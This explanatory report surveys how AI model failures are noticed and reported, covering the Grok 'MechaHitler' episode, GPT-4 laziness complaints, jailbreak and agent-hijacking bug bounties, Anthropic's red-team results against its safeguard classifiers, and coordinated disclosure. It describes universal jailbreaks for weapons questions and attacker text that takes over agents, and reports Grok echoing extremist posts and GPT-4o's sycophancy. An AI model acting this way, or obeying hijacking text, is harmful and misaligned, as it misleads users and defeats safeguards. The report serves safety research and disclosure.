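xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted much faster when its chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X, where it answers people in public. By Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without any prompting. xAI dates the cause to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the bad responses the next morning, and the company switched off Grok's replies later that day, after the update had been live for 16 hours.

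xAI published a fuller explanation on the night of 11 July. The update had accidentally brought back old instructions that Grok was no longer meant to use. Staff ran experiments, including removing instructions one by one, and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions in place, Grok tended to echo extremist posts in a thread when it should have challenged them or declined to answer. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

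This account may be incomplete. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as TIME reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*. But on 12 July, according to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements could be right if the instructions brought out tendencies that the model already had. In that case, xAI had removed the instructions but would need to retrain the model to remove the tendencies. Outsiders could read the new prompt, but they could learn nothing from it about the model's training.

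Public outrage was probably one reason xAI acted quickly, but the company also had an easier job than Anthropic. Grok's posts were public, so staff could read the offensive answer and the messages that led to it without asking anyone for a transcript. They could also switch off Grok's replies to stop the harm before they understood it. To do the same, Anthropic would have had to shut down a service that was working for most people. xAI did not explain in its statement whether staff first learned of the posts from users or from the company's own monitoring.

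### Why most complaints are hard to use

People also complain that a model has got worse when the developer has not changed it recently. In late November 2023, users began to say that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become lazy. One user quoted by Digital Trends (2023) asked for a table and got only the first three lines. The Independent reported that others complained on Reddit and OpenAI's forum, where some guessed that the company was shortening answers to save computing power.

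In its reply on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness was not intentional. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), it explained that a change in behaviour can affect only some prompts, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice it. Users may therefore have taken weeks to notice faults that had been present since the November update. Seven weeks after its first reply, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce the laziness, according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

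Meanwhile, users proposed their own explanations, including that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when he told it the month was May, but CIO Dive reported that some other users could not reproduce his result.

Formal tests can also mislead. Earlier in 2023, researchers tested whether GPT-4 could still recognise prime numbers, using only numbers that were prime. A model that had merely switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would seem to have lost the skill. The models did far better when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried numbers that were not prime, according to the news item *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*.

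Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had real faults 17 days after a commenter in bcherny's thread questioned complaints that it had got worse. The commenter pointed out that people had made the same complaint about models since GPT-4 without offering evidence, even though they had their old conversations to compare. Some people conclude from this history that users get used to a new model and start to expect more of it. The objection is reasonable for many complaints, but evidence was harder to keep than the commenter assumed. Another participant said that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default, so most people who sensed a decline could rely only on their memories.

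Outside measurements did not settle the question either. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the newest Claude model introduced a security weakness in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older models. Veracode's figures barely differ between models and don't measure how Claude Code changed over the month, though Nolan presents both firms' results as signs of a decline.

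Whether a complaint gets a reply also depends on who makes it. Cherny replied to Laurenzo's issue after four days, which included a weekend, and within hours of it reaching Hacker News, where it collected 1,309 points. Laurenzo had a senior job and thousands of sessions to analyse. A hobbyist with the same problem and twenty followers might have got no reply. Unanswered complaints are also much harder to study than famous ones.

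A typical screenshot also leaves out information an engineer needs to reproduce the failure. The father's screenshot would show the dose but not the weight he had given ten minutes earlier, and probably not the model's version.

People share what shocks or amuses them, so a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler makes a better post than one that gets a number wrong, even if the wrong number puts more people in danger. Visibility may also have mattered, on a smaller scale, for Anthropic's bugs in 2025. The bug that put Thai words in English answers was easy to spot and photograph, and it lasted 8 days, while the much less visible server mix-up lasted 30. But Anthropic was already investigating complaints when the Thai words appeared, so this comparison can't prove that visibility made the difference.

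### Does public pressure work when private reports do not?

Many users believe that companies ignore private reports until somebody embarrasses them publicly, and the events of 2025 and 2026 partly support this. After a month of public anger and cancelled subscriptions, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, opened an account on X to explain product decisions and promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. xAI published Grok's system prompt and issued a public apology. A few hundred thumbs-down ratings probably would not have led to such a public apology. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days, while users were posting examples of its sycophancy.

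Nobody can observe how the companies would have responded to the same reports in private. Anthropic credited its fixes to people who had used the "/feedback" command and people who had posted specific, reproducible examples online, both of which gave engineers something they could test. A large number of angry posts without examples may persuade a company to look for a fault, but they don't help it locate the fault. Anthropic was already under heavy pressure in early April and still needed more than a week to trace the reasoning bug.

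Pressure can also make a company defensive. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency and points to the detail in its postmortem. But Cherny's first long reply on Hacker News defended the medium setting as the best balance for most users, and 17 days later the company called that setting the wrong tradeoff. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information while the problem was happening, because many had assumed the fault was their own.

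Going public has other drawbacks, since anyone who wants to misuse a jailbreak can learn it from a post that demonstrates it. Public complaints also work best for people the company is afraid of losing. The programmers who complained about Claude Code were paying customers who could switch to OpenAI's rival product, Codex, and OpenAI released a new model the same day Anthropic published its postmortem. A parent who asks a free chatbot about medicine twice a year has much less influence.

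## What do jailbreak and safety bug bounties pay for, and what have they found?

People who find a flaw can sometimes report it through a bug bounty and be paid, rather than post it publicly and hope someone at the company reads it. AI developers quickly adopted bounties for ordinary security holes, such as a way into another person's account. They took longer to pay for flaws in how a model behaves, and still pay for only a few kinds.

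### From excluding jailbreaks to paying for some of them

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles submissions and payments. Rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000, depending on severity and impact. Within about a day, more than 500 people had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 14 vulnerabilities, as Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*. Submitters learned within two hours, on average, whether their report was valid.

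OpenAI's programme did not cover the model's behaviour. According to htxt.co.za, a South African technology site, it excluded jailbreaks, safety bypasses and getting the model to explain how to do bad things. OpenAI wanted such reports on a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The company promised credit only for a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. Bad advice from a chatbot rarely meets that condition, unlike ordinary software flaws such as a broken login page.

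Anthropic started paying for jailbreaks earlier. By August 2024 it had an invite-only bounty on the HackerOne platform for safety problems in its released models. It then added a programme for unreleased safeguards, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. The maximum rose to $25,000 in May 2025 and had reached $35,000 by March 2026.

In mid-2025, a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, listed no OpenAI payments for universal jailbreaks, only a scheme that had given some researchers early access to new models. OpenAI then ran private campaigns on biological risk for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In March 2026 it launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, and in July it turned the biology campaign into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. A kind of report that earned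 nothing in 2023 can now earn $50,000, but only if the jailbreak is universal, it defeats the biology challenge and OpenAI has admitted the finder to the programme.

### What each programme covers

The $7,500 maximum for OpenAI's safety programme comes from Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The Google figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares the three companies. "None mentioned" means neither the company's announcement nor the post describes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

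| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | NDA | Maximum | Where other findings go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways round account controls | Public | None mentioned | $7,500 | Access flaws go to the security bounty, and some jailbreaks fit private campaigns |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biology challenge | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000 | The safety or security bounty |
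| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Yes, even for fixed jailbreaks | $35,000 | Technical vulnerabilities go to a security disclosure form |
| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models | Public | None mentioned | $20,000 | Content problems go to in-product feedback |

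Google pays more for flaws in its more important products, so a flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, its note-taking tool. It does not pay for prompt injection alone, but it can pay when an injection makes one of its products take an action that clearly harms security.

Less information is available about the other large developers' bounties. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, and xAI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. Both may have changed their rules since mid-2025. Quinn reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to AI but doesn't describe any terms for jailbreaks.

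In May 2025, Anthropic also began letting people outside its private programme report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they had found on social media or forums (Anthropic, 2025). According to the forum post, the form included a test question, and Anthropic promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days but did not say it would pay for them.

In 2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Claude Fable 5 model, after one such jailbreak had contributed to the model's temporary withdrawal. It gave no reward amounts when it announced the programme. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed the programme as a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and pointed out that ChatGPT's bounty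 still excluded them.

### How a universal-jailbreak bounty works

Both OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may take part in their bounties. For OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), applicants had to submit their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited biology testers from a list it had already vetted. OpenAI's current programme accepts applications at any time and asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and must sign an NDA before they start. Anthropic also reviews applications on a rolling basis and sends invitations through HackerOne.

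The company then gives everyone the same secret set of harmful questions. OpenAI's 2025 challenge had ten questions. To win the main prize, an entrant needed a single jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer all ten, starting from a new chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The later round for GPT-5.5 had five questions, according to the forum post.

A fixed set of questions makes it harder to win with a lucky answer to an easy one, and gives both sides something definite to check. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. In a bounty, the company knows which model the participant attacked and what a dangerous answer would contain.

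Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants free access, for authorised testing only, to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current safeguard classifiers. This saves them the cost of thousands of failed attempts and protects them from being mistaken for real attackers, which is a risk when testing on an ordinary account.

Grading is hard because a model can answer a question without giving useful information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method Anthropic used in its first large test. A model without safeguards helps produce a marking scheme for each question, listing the facts and steps that a harmful answer would contain. Another model awards points for each one it finds in the answer the participant obtained. That answer counts if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answer.

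Grading the amount of detail matters because some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. An attacker who used the first to get past the safeguards would get many wrong answers.

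The payment depends on how much the jailbreak achieves. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions, $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several different prompts, and smaller discretionary awards for partial success. Anyone who found a second universal jailbreak was not guaranteed a payment. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough to qualify.

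Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its public rules to retest each reported jailbreak after a fix. Retesting happens less formally, when participants attack the next version. Anthropic updates the free copy that participants test to match the classifiers on its latest model, so they can rerun an old attack and see whether it still works. OpenAI also switches to newer models, and on 27 July 2026 it stopped testing of GPT-5.5 and continued with GPT-5.6.

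### Anthropic's first bounty and the public challenge

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 took part over two months. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. Nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's.

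One report looked like a successful jailbreak, but the team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer. A programming error had let the participant receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, before the answer stopped. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in how Anthropic had connected its systems. The DEF CON hackers found a similar flaw in how OLMo and WildGuard were connected.

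The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use because it refused many harmless requests. A classifier could pass any bounty by blocking every question about chemistry, so the number of successful attacks means little without the number of harmless requests refused.

Anthropic then let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a public website from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Participants passed a level by getting an answer that an automatic grader judged detailed enough to be harmful. There was no prize money until 5 February, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

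Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. That count may leave out everyone who failed at the start, because Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a pair working together, did so in the last two days.

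| Entrant | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Universal jailbreak |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal |
| Valen Tagliabue | Passed all eight levels first, without a universal jailbreak |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels without a universal jailbreak |

Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline because some questions required substantial changes to it and the last required parts of the answer to be supplied in advance. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two winners, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts all four winners as teams.

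The grader, a version of Claude, made some mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that a second marking would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people pressed the button again to have their work re-marked, and staff re-marked the work of two participants who had passed seven levels but failed the eighth.

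Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have updated them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has no seven-day deadline and no reason to tell Anthropic about a success.

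### What the later programmes found

Cunningham and colleagues report the most detailed later results, showing how well four versions of the safeguards withstood participants' attacks using eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
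|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the thirteen attacks on the first version got answers to every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack did as well against the second version, and it took 100 hours. For the third and fourth versions, Cunningham and colleagues say that no attack in the bounty got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. That is a stricter test of an attack, so the later versions may look somewhat better than they would have under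 the earlier test.

The drop from 1.9 to 0.5 is also uncertain because the final figure is based on a single success. Even if the last version were no better than the third, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one success about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the first, that would happen about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the reward structure along the way. The results are consistent with a real improvement, but they don't show how large it was.

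According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So when bounty participants fail to find a universal jailbreak, it shows only that those people didn't find one under those rules and for that money. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version after 1,700 hours of testing.

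The testing led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Attacks on the first version had succeeded partly because one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer without the prompt, so a harmful answer could look innocent on its own. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that checks both together, then reduced the computing power it needed. The final version was stronger and also refused fewer harmless requests. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of them, compared with a 0.38% increase in refusals for the original system.

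OpenAI has published much less. When it announced the continuing bio bounty in July 2026, it did not say how many people had taken part in earlier rounds, how long they had spent, or whether anyone had won the full prize.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

The programme OpenAI launched in March 2026 mostly covers agents, AI systems that can act for a user by browsing the web, sending email or running code. It pays for reports of text written by an attacker that reliably takes over somebody's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the reporter can show that the harm is plausible and material. Many of the eligible flaws involve the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other apps such as email and databases.

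Two further categories protect OpenAI more directly. One covers answers that reveal the company's proprietary information, including details of how its models reason. The other covers ways to bypass its account controls, for example to evade a ban.

OpenAI's bounty program excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. The exclusion also covers more serious jailbreaks, such as those for dangerous information in a field where OpenAI has no private campaign, unless the company makes an exception. 0DIN, an independent bounty business for generative AI, buys jailbreak reports of this more serious kind. It says it held eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before that model returned to service, though it has a commercial interest in reporting a high number.

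Few people seem to have earned much from the programme. A few days after the launch, Quinn found that Bugcrowd listed two rewards, averaging $500. The forum post later reported six, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is the minimum reward, every reward in those three months must have been $250. If Quinn's two early rewards are among the six and the other four were all $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. The post gives the starting date as July 2025, but OpenAI announced the programme in March 2026, so the six rewards came over a shorter period than the post implies.

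OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in just under three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI raised its maximum payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but Quinn reports that the average payment was only $590.95 over the three months before the safety bounty launched. Finders can infer very little about the usual payment in either programme from the advertised maximum.

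In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings, and an exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, which would have earned $6,500 before and could now earn $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. That is slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, and about seven times the maximum reward at launch for a hijacked agent.

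### Are the restrictions justified?

The forum post argues that these programmes are too narrow and should pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and isn't simple user error, including jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. Hallucinations would qualify too, once they became so rare that a company's own tests no longer found new ones.

The developers' main reply is that many such reports give them nothing to fix. This argument was stronger in 2023, when the usual remedy for a jailbreak was to retrain the model. Anthropic has since shown that a company with separate safeguard classifiers can learn something specific from successful attacks and act on it.

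Classifiers don't help with ordinary bad answers such as the father's wrong dose. A bounty could still cover reports like his if it required evidence of a pattern, but then he would have to run the same conversation dozens of times and record the results. A parent with a sick child would not do that for $500, though a hobbyist might.

The developers' second reason is that reviewing reports takes a lot of staff time. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's own records, found that most reports to its bounty programmes did not lead to a bug for a product team to fix, though security engineers had to assess all of them. AI tools have made it easier to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. According to Clubic, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports,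 many of them machine-written. Anthropic gave a similar but milder reason in 2025, saying it kept its programme invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback.

The forum post suggests having a language model grade submissions first. Anthropic's challenge shows that this can work well when every participant answers the same eight questions and the grader can compare each response with one from a model without safeguards. An open programme has no fixed questions or comparison answers, so the grader would have to judge whether a flaw nobody had thought of was real, new and serious, and it could wrongly reject a report the company needed.

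OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents also saves reviewers' time. A reviewer who wants a 90% chance of seeing an attack work at least once needs four attempts if it works half the time, but 22 if it works one time in ten. However, a malicious web page that hijacked one agent in ten would fail the test and still hijack about 100 of the first 1,000 agents that read it. The forum post calls the requirement far too high and gives the example of terrorists who need a jailbreak to work only once, but OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure to hijacked agents, not to jailbreaks. The detailed rules, as quoted in the post, also allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was no fluke, though a researcher who read only the announcement might never submit one.

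Jailbreak bounties have good reason for some secrecy. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in itself, and few people would argue for publishing it while it still works. Anthropic's NDA goes further. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, anything about the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. The restriction on fixed jailbreaks may be justified too, since the same attack could work on another company's model. But then that company also needs to know, and the finder can't warn it without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit. Some capable finders refuse to sign such terms, so their discoveries never enter the programme.

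Companies can publish the results of a bounty while keeping dangerous details private. Anthropic has published the number of participants, attempts, hours and successes, and the general kinds of technique that worked, without revealing a usable jailbreak for weapons. OpenAI could release the same figures for its bio bounty, and the risk of misuse doesn't explain why it hasn't.

The complaint about low pay is harder to judge. Anthropic's $55,000 for 3,700 hours comes to about $15 an hour, and nearly all the participants got nothing. Some of them probably took part for fun or reputation, and hundreds had joined a contest that opened with no prize. For professional testers, a month spent looking for security flaws with known rewards is safer than a month spent on a secret challenge that nobody may have beaten. OpenAI now offers security researchers loyalty bonuses and extra money for a reliable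 demonstration, and promised to top up any reward from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new ranges.

OpenAI does not publish an account of the safety reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell why it has paid for so few. According to the forum post, the most likely explanation is that its products are already fairly robust, but it is also possible that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The number of submissions and a rough breakdown of the reasons for rejection would do much to show which explanation is right. Six rewards from twenty reports would suggest that hardly anyone is looking for problems, while six from two thousand would mean either that a great many reports had little merit or that the reviewer was very strict.

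## How do researchers disclose a model flaw, and how long does a fix take?

A researcher can use coordinated disclosure to tell the developer about a finding that fits no bounty, or to avoid signing an NDA. It often pays nothing, but it can work even with a company that has no formal programme, as long as somebody there reads the email.

### How it works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that she can read other customers' invoices in an accounting program. She sends the vendor a private report with the steps to reproduce the problem. Someone at the vendor acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real. The two sides then agree on an *embargo*, commonly ninety days, during which she says nothing in public so that criminals don't learn of the flaw before customers have a fix. The vendor releases a patch, and both sides disclose the flaw publicly. The flaw often gets a number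 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.

The embargo needs an end date because the vendor might otherwise see little reason to hurry. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up a disclosure process.

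A flaw in several vendors' products takes more work to disclose, because the first vendor to publish exposes the other vendors' customers. Security researchers have written a formal protocol for such cases, called Vultron, which tracks the state of each case, including whether a vendor knows of the flaw and whether a fix exists.

Companies differ widely in how quickly they promise to respond. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the vendor policies that mention AI give a concrete timeline for responding to reports, but only 31% of the other policies make any commitment about timing. Some promise an answer within 90 days, others "as soon as possible". Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI in their policies, so the 65% figure describes a small group.

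### Where the process strains

Coordinated disclosure works best when both sides can tell whether the flaw is fixed. An accounting program either shows users other people's invoices or it doesn't, but a model has no clear line between broken and working. If a developer retrains its chatbot and a dosing error falls from one conversation in five to one in two hundred, a researcher under embargo has to decide whether that counts as fixed, with little guidance from software security practice.

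Some model flaws may never get a full fix, so the embargo has no natural end. If the researcher publishes a working jailbreak after 90 days, anyone can use it, but if she stays silent, other developers and the public don't learn that the safeguards are weaker than they look. She can compromise by describing the type of failure without the prompt, though readers then have to take her word for it.

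Outsiders also struggle to verify a fix. Once the developer changes the model on its own servers, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce the original failure, so the researcher can't easily prove that it was real or measure how much the change helped.

When a flaw affects several companies, finding the right recipients takes a lot of work. AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues more than once where to report flaws that involved several developers. The answer was usually several places, each with its own form and rules. Even reporting a flaw to several companies may not get it fixed. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and colleagues reported one weakness to several companies that sold language-processing models but received little response. Most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

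Many AI failures also fall outside what security teams handle. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most incidents concerned content safety, while the policies and the academic literature focused on technical vulnerabilities. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because technical flaws reported privately and then fixed would rarely become public incidents.

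### Three proposed remedies

Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The first is a standard flaw report, so that a finder writes up the problem once and every recipient gets the details it needs. The second is for developers to offer safe harbour, and the third is a body that would route each report to all the affected developers.

Each remedy depends to some extent on the others. A standard form helps little if researchers are afraid to send it, and one developer's safe harbour does not protect a researcher who tests a rival's model for the same flaw. Sending reports to many recipients also carries a risk, because each additional recipient could leak the flaw before it is fixed.

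### Safe harbour in 2026

Software researchers have mainly feared lawsuits and prosecution. AI researchers also have to worry about losing their accounts, because a closed model is available only through services its developer controls. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws.

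Developers have some reason to be cautious about offering safe harbour. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants to make one, so unconditional protection would give every attacker an excuse. Safe harbours therefore cover only good-faith research. Under HackerOne's definition, research conducted for extortion does not qualify, and researchers should ask the company before doing anything that might be borderline. That advice suits a planned study better than a hobbyist who finds a flaw by accident and keeps testing it.

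The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy binds prosecutors, but a company can still sue a researcher or close her account. It is also unclear how far "security research" includes studying a model that gives bad advice.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement of authorisation and legal protection that companies can adopt for AI testing. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect researchers who study unintended behaviour and outputs, in fields such as AI safety, as well as those who look for conventional security holes. This is an advance, but it protects researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

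Before HackerOne's statement, roughly one in five of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had some form of safe-harbour clause. These clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI (about 32 vendors) and 18% of those that didn't (about 22). A clause may protect less than it appears to if it covers only research within the policy's scope. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and eight of them ruled it out of scope.

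### What the OLMo trial showed about writing a report

At a DEF CON trial in August 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in the open model OLMo. The trial showed how hard it is to write a good flaw report. McGregor and colleagues describe each report as a scientific argument and each review as a small peer review. The organisers told participants that a flaw had to be significant and supported by evidence, and that the behaviour had to conflict with OLMo's documentation.

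For the last criterion, the team first had to write down what OLMo was supposed to do. They wrote a new model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance. It deliberately overstated what OLMo could do, presenting it as suitable for all common uses of a language model. Most commercial developers have reason to claim less. If a company's terms tell users not to rely on its chatbot for medical advice, a strict reviewer could reject the dosing report because the company never promised a correct dose. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting violations of unwritten policies as flaws.

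The evidence criterion caused the most trouble. Participants were used to software security, where one working demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but the reviewers wanted proof of a pattern. For example, if the father ran his conversation 20 times and got four wrong doses, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. With 20 wrong doses in 100 runs, the range would narrow to about 13% to 29%. Either result would be far more persuasive than one screenshot, but running a ten-minute conversation 100 times by hand would take more than 16 hours.

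A researcher can also exaggerate a flaw by sending ten bad answers and leaving out a thousand good ones. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their failed attempts. Reviewers who checked the records still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Participants could not label each answer in the software as, say, safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues thought that adding this feature would have improved the process more than any other change.

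During the first day, participants were frustrated that single examples earned nothing, so the organisers introduced a $50 award for interesting ones and kept $500 for systematic flaws. People then produced single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk, and the organisers stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer disliked both the original standard and the later restriction. After several discussions with the reviewers, he learned to show systematic failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments.

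Several participants were writing good reports by the end, but they had experts in the room who answered questions and returned drafts with comments. The reviewers doubted that the event would have worked without this personal contact. A developer that receives reports by web form can't easily offer the same help, so the form has to include more guidance on how to write a good report.

### FLARE-AI

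FLARE-AI is an attempt to build two of the three remedies, the standard report and the routing. Longpre and colleagues first identified problems with the existing forms, including the difficulty of finding the right one and problems with scope, missing information, coordination and illegal material.

Researchers often can't tell what a disclosure form covers. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty, and OpenAI has more than one form that could cover the same problem. Organisations also categorise flaws and harms differently, so a report written for one can't easily be transferred to another.

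The forms also vary greatly in length. In the comparison below, CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and ATLAS is a project by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, on attacks against AI systems.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic vulnerability form | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
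| Google AI bounty | 8 to 9 | 10 to 12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes |

A longer form gives the developer more information but can still omit important questions. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only two of the twelve systems, those of the CERT Coordination Center and Google, include this question.

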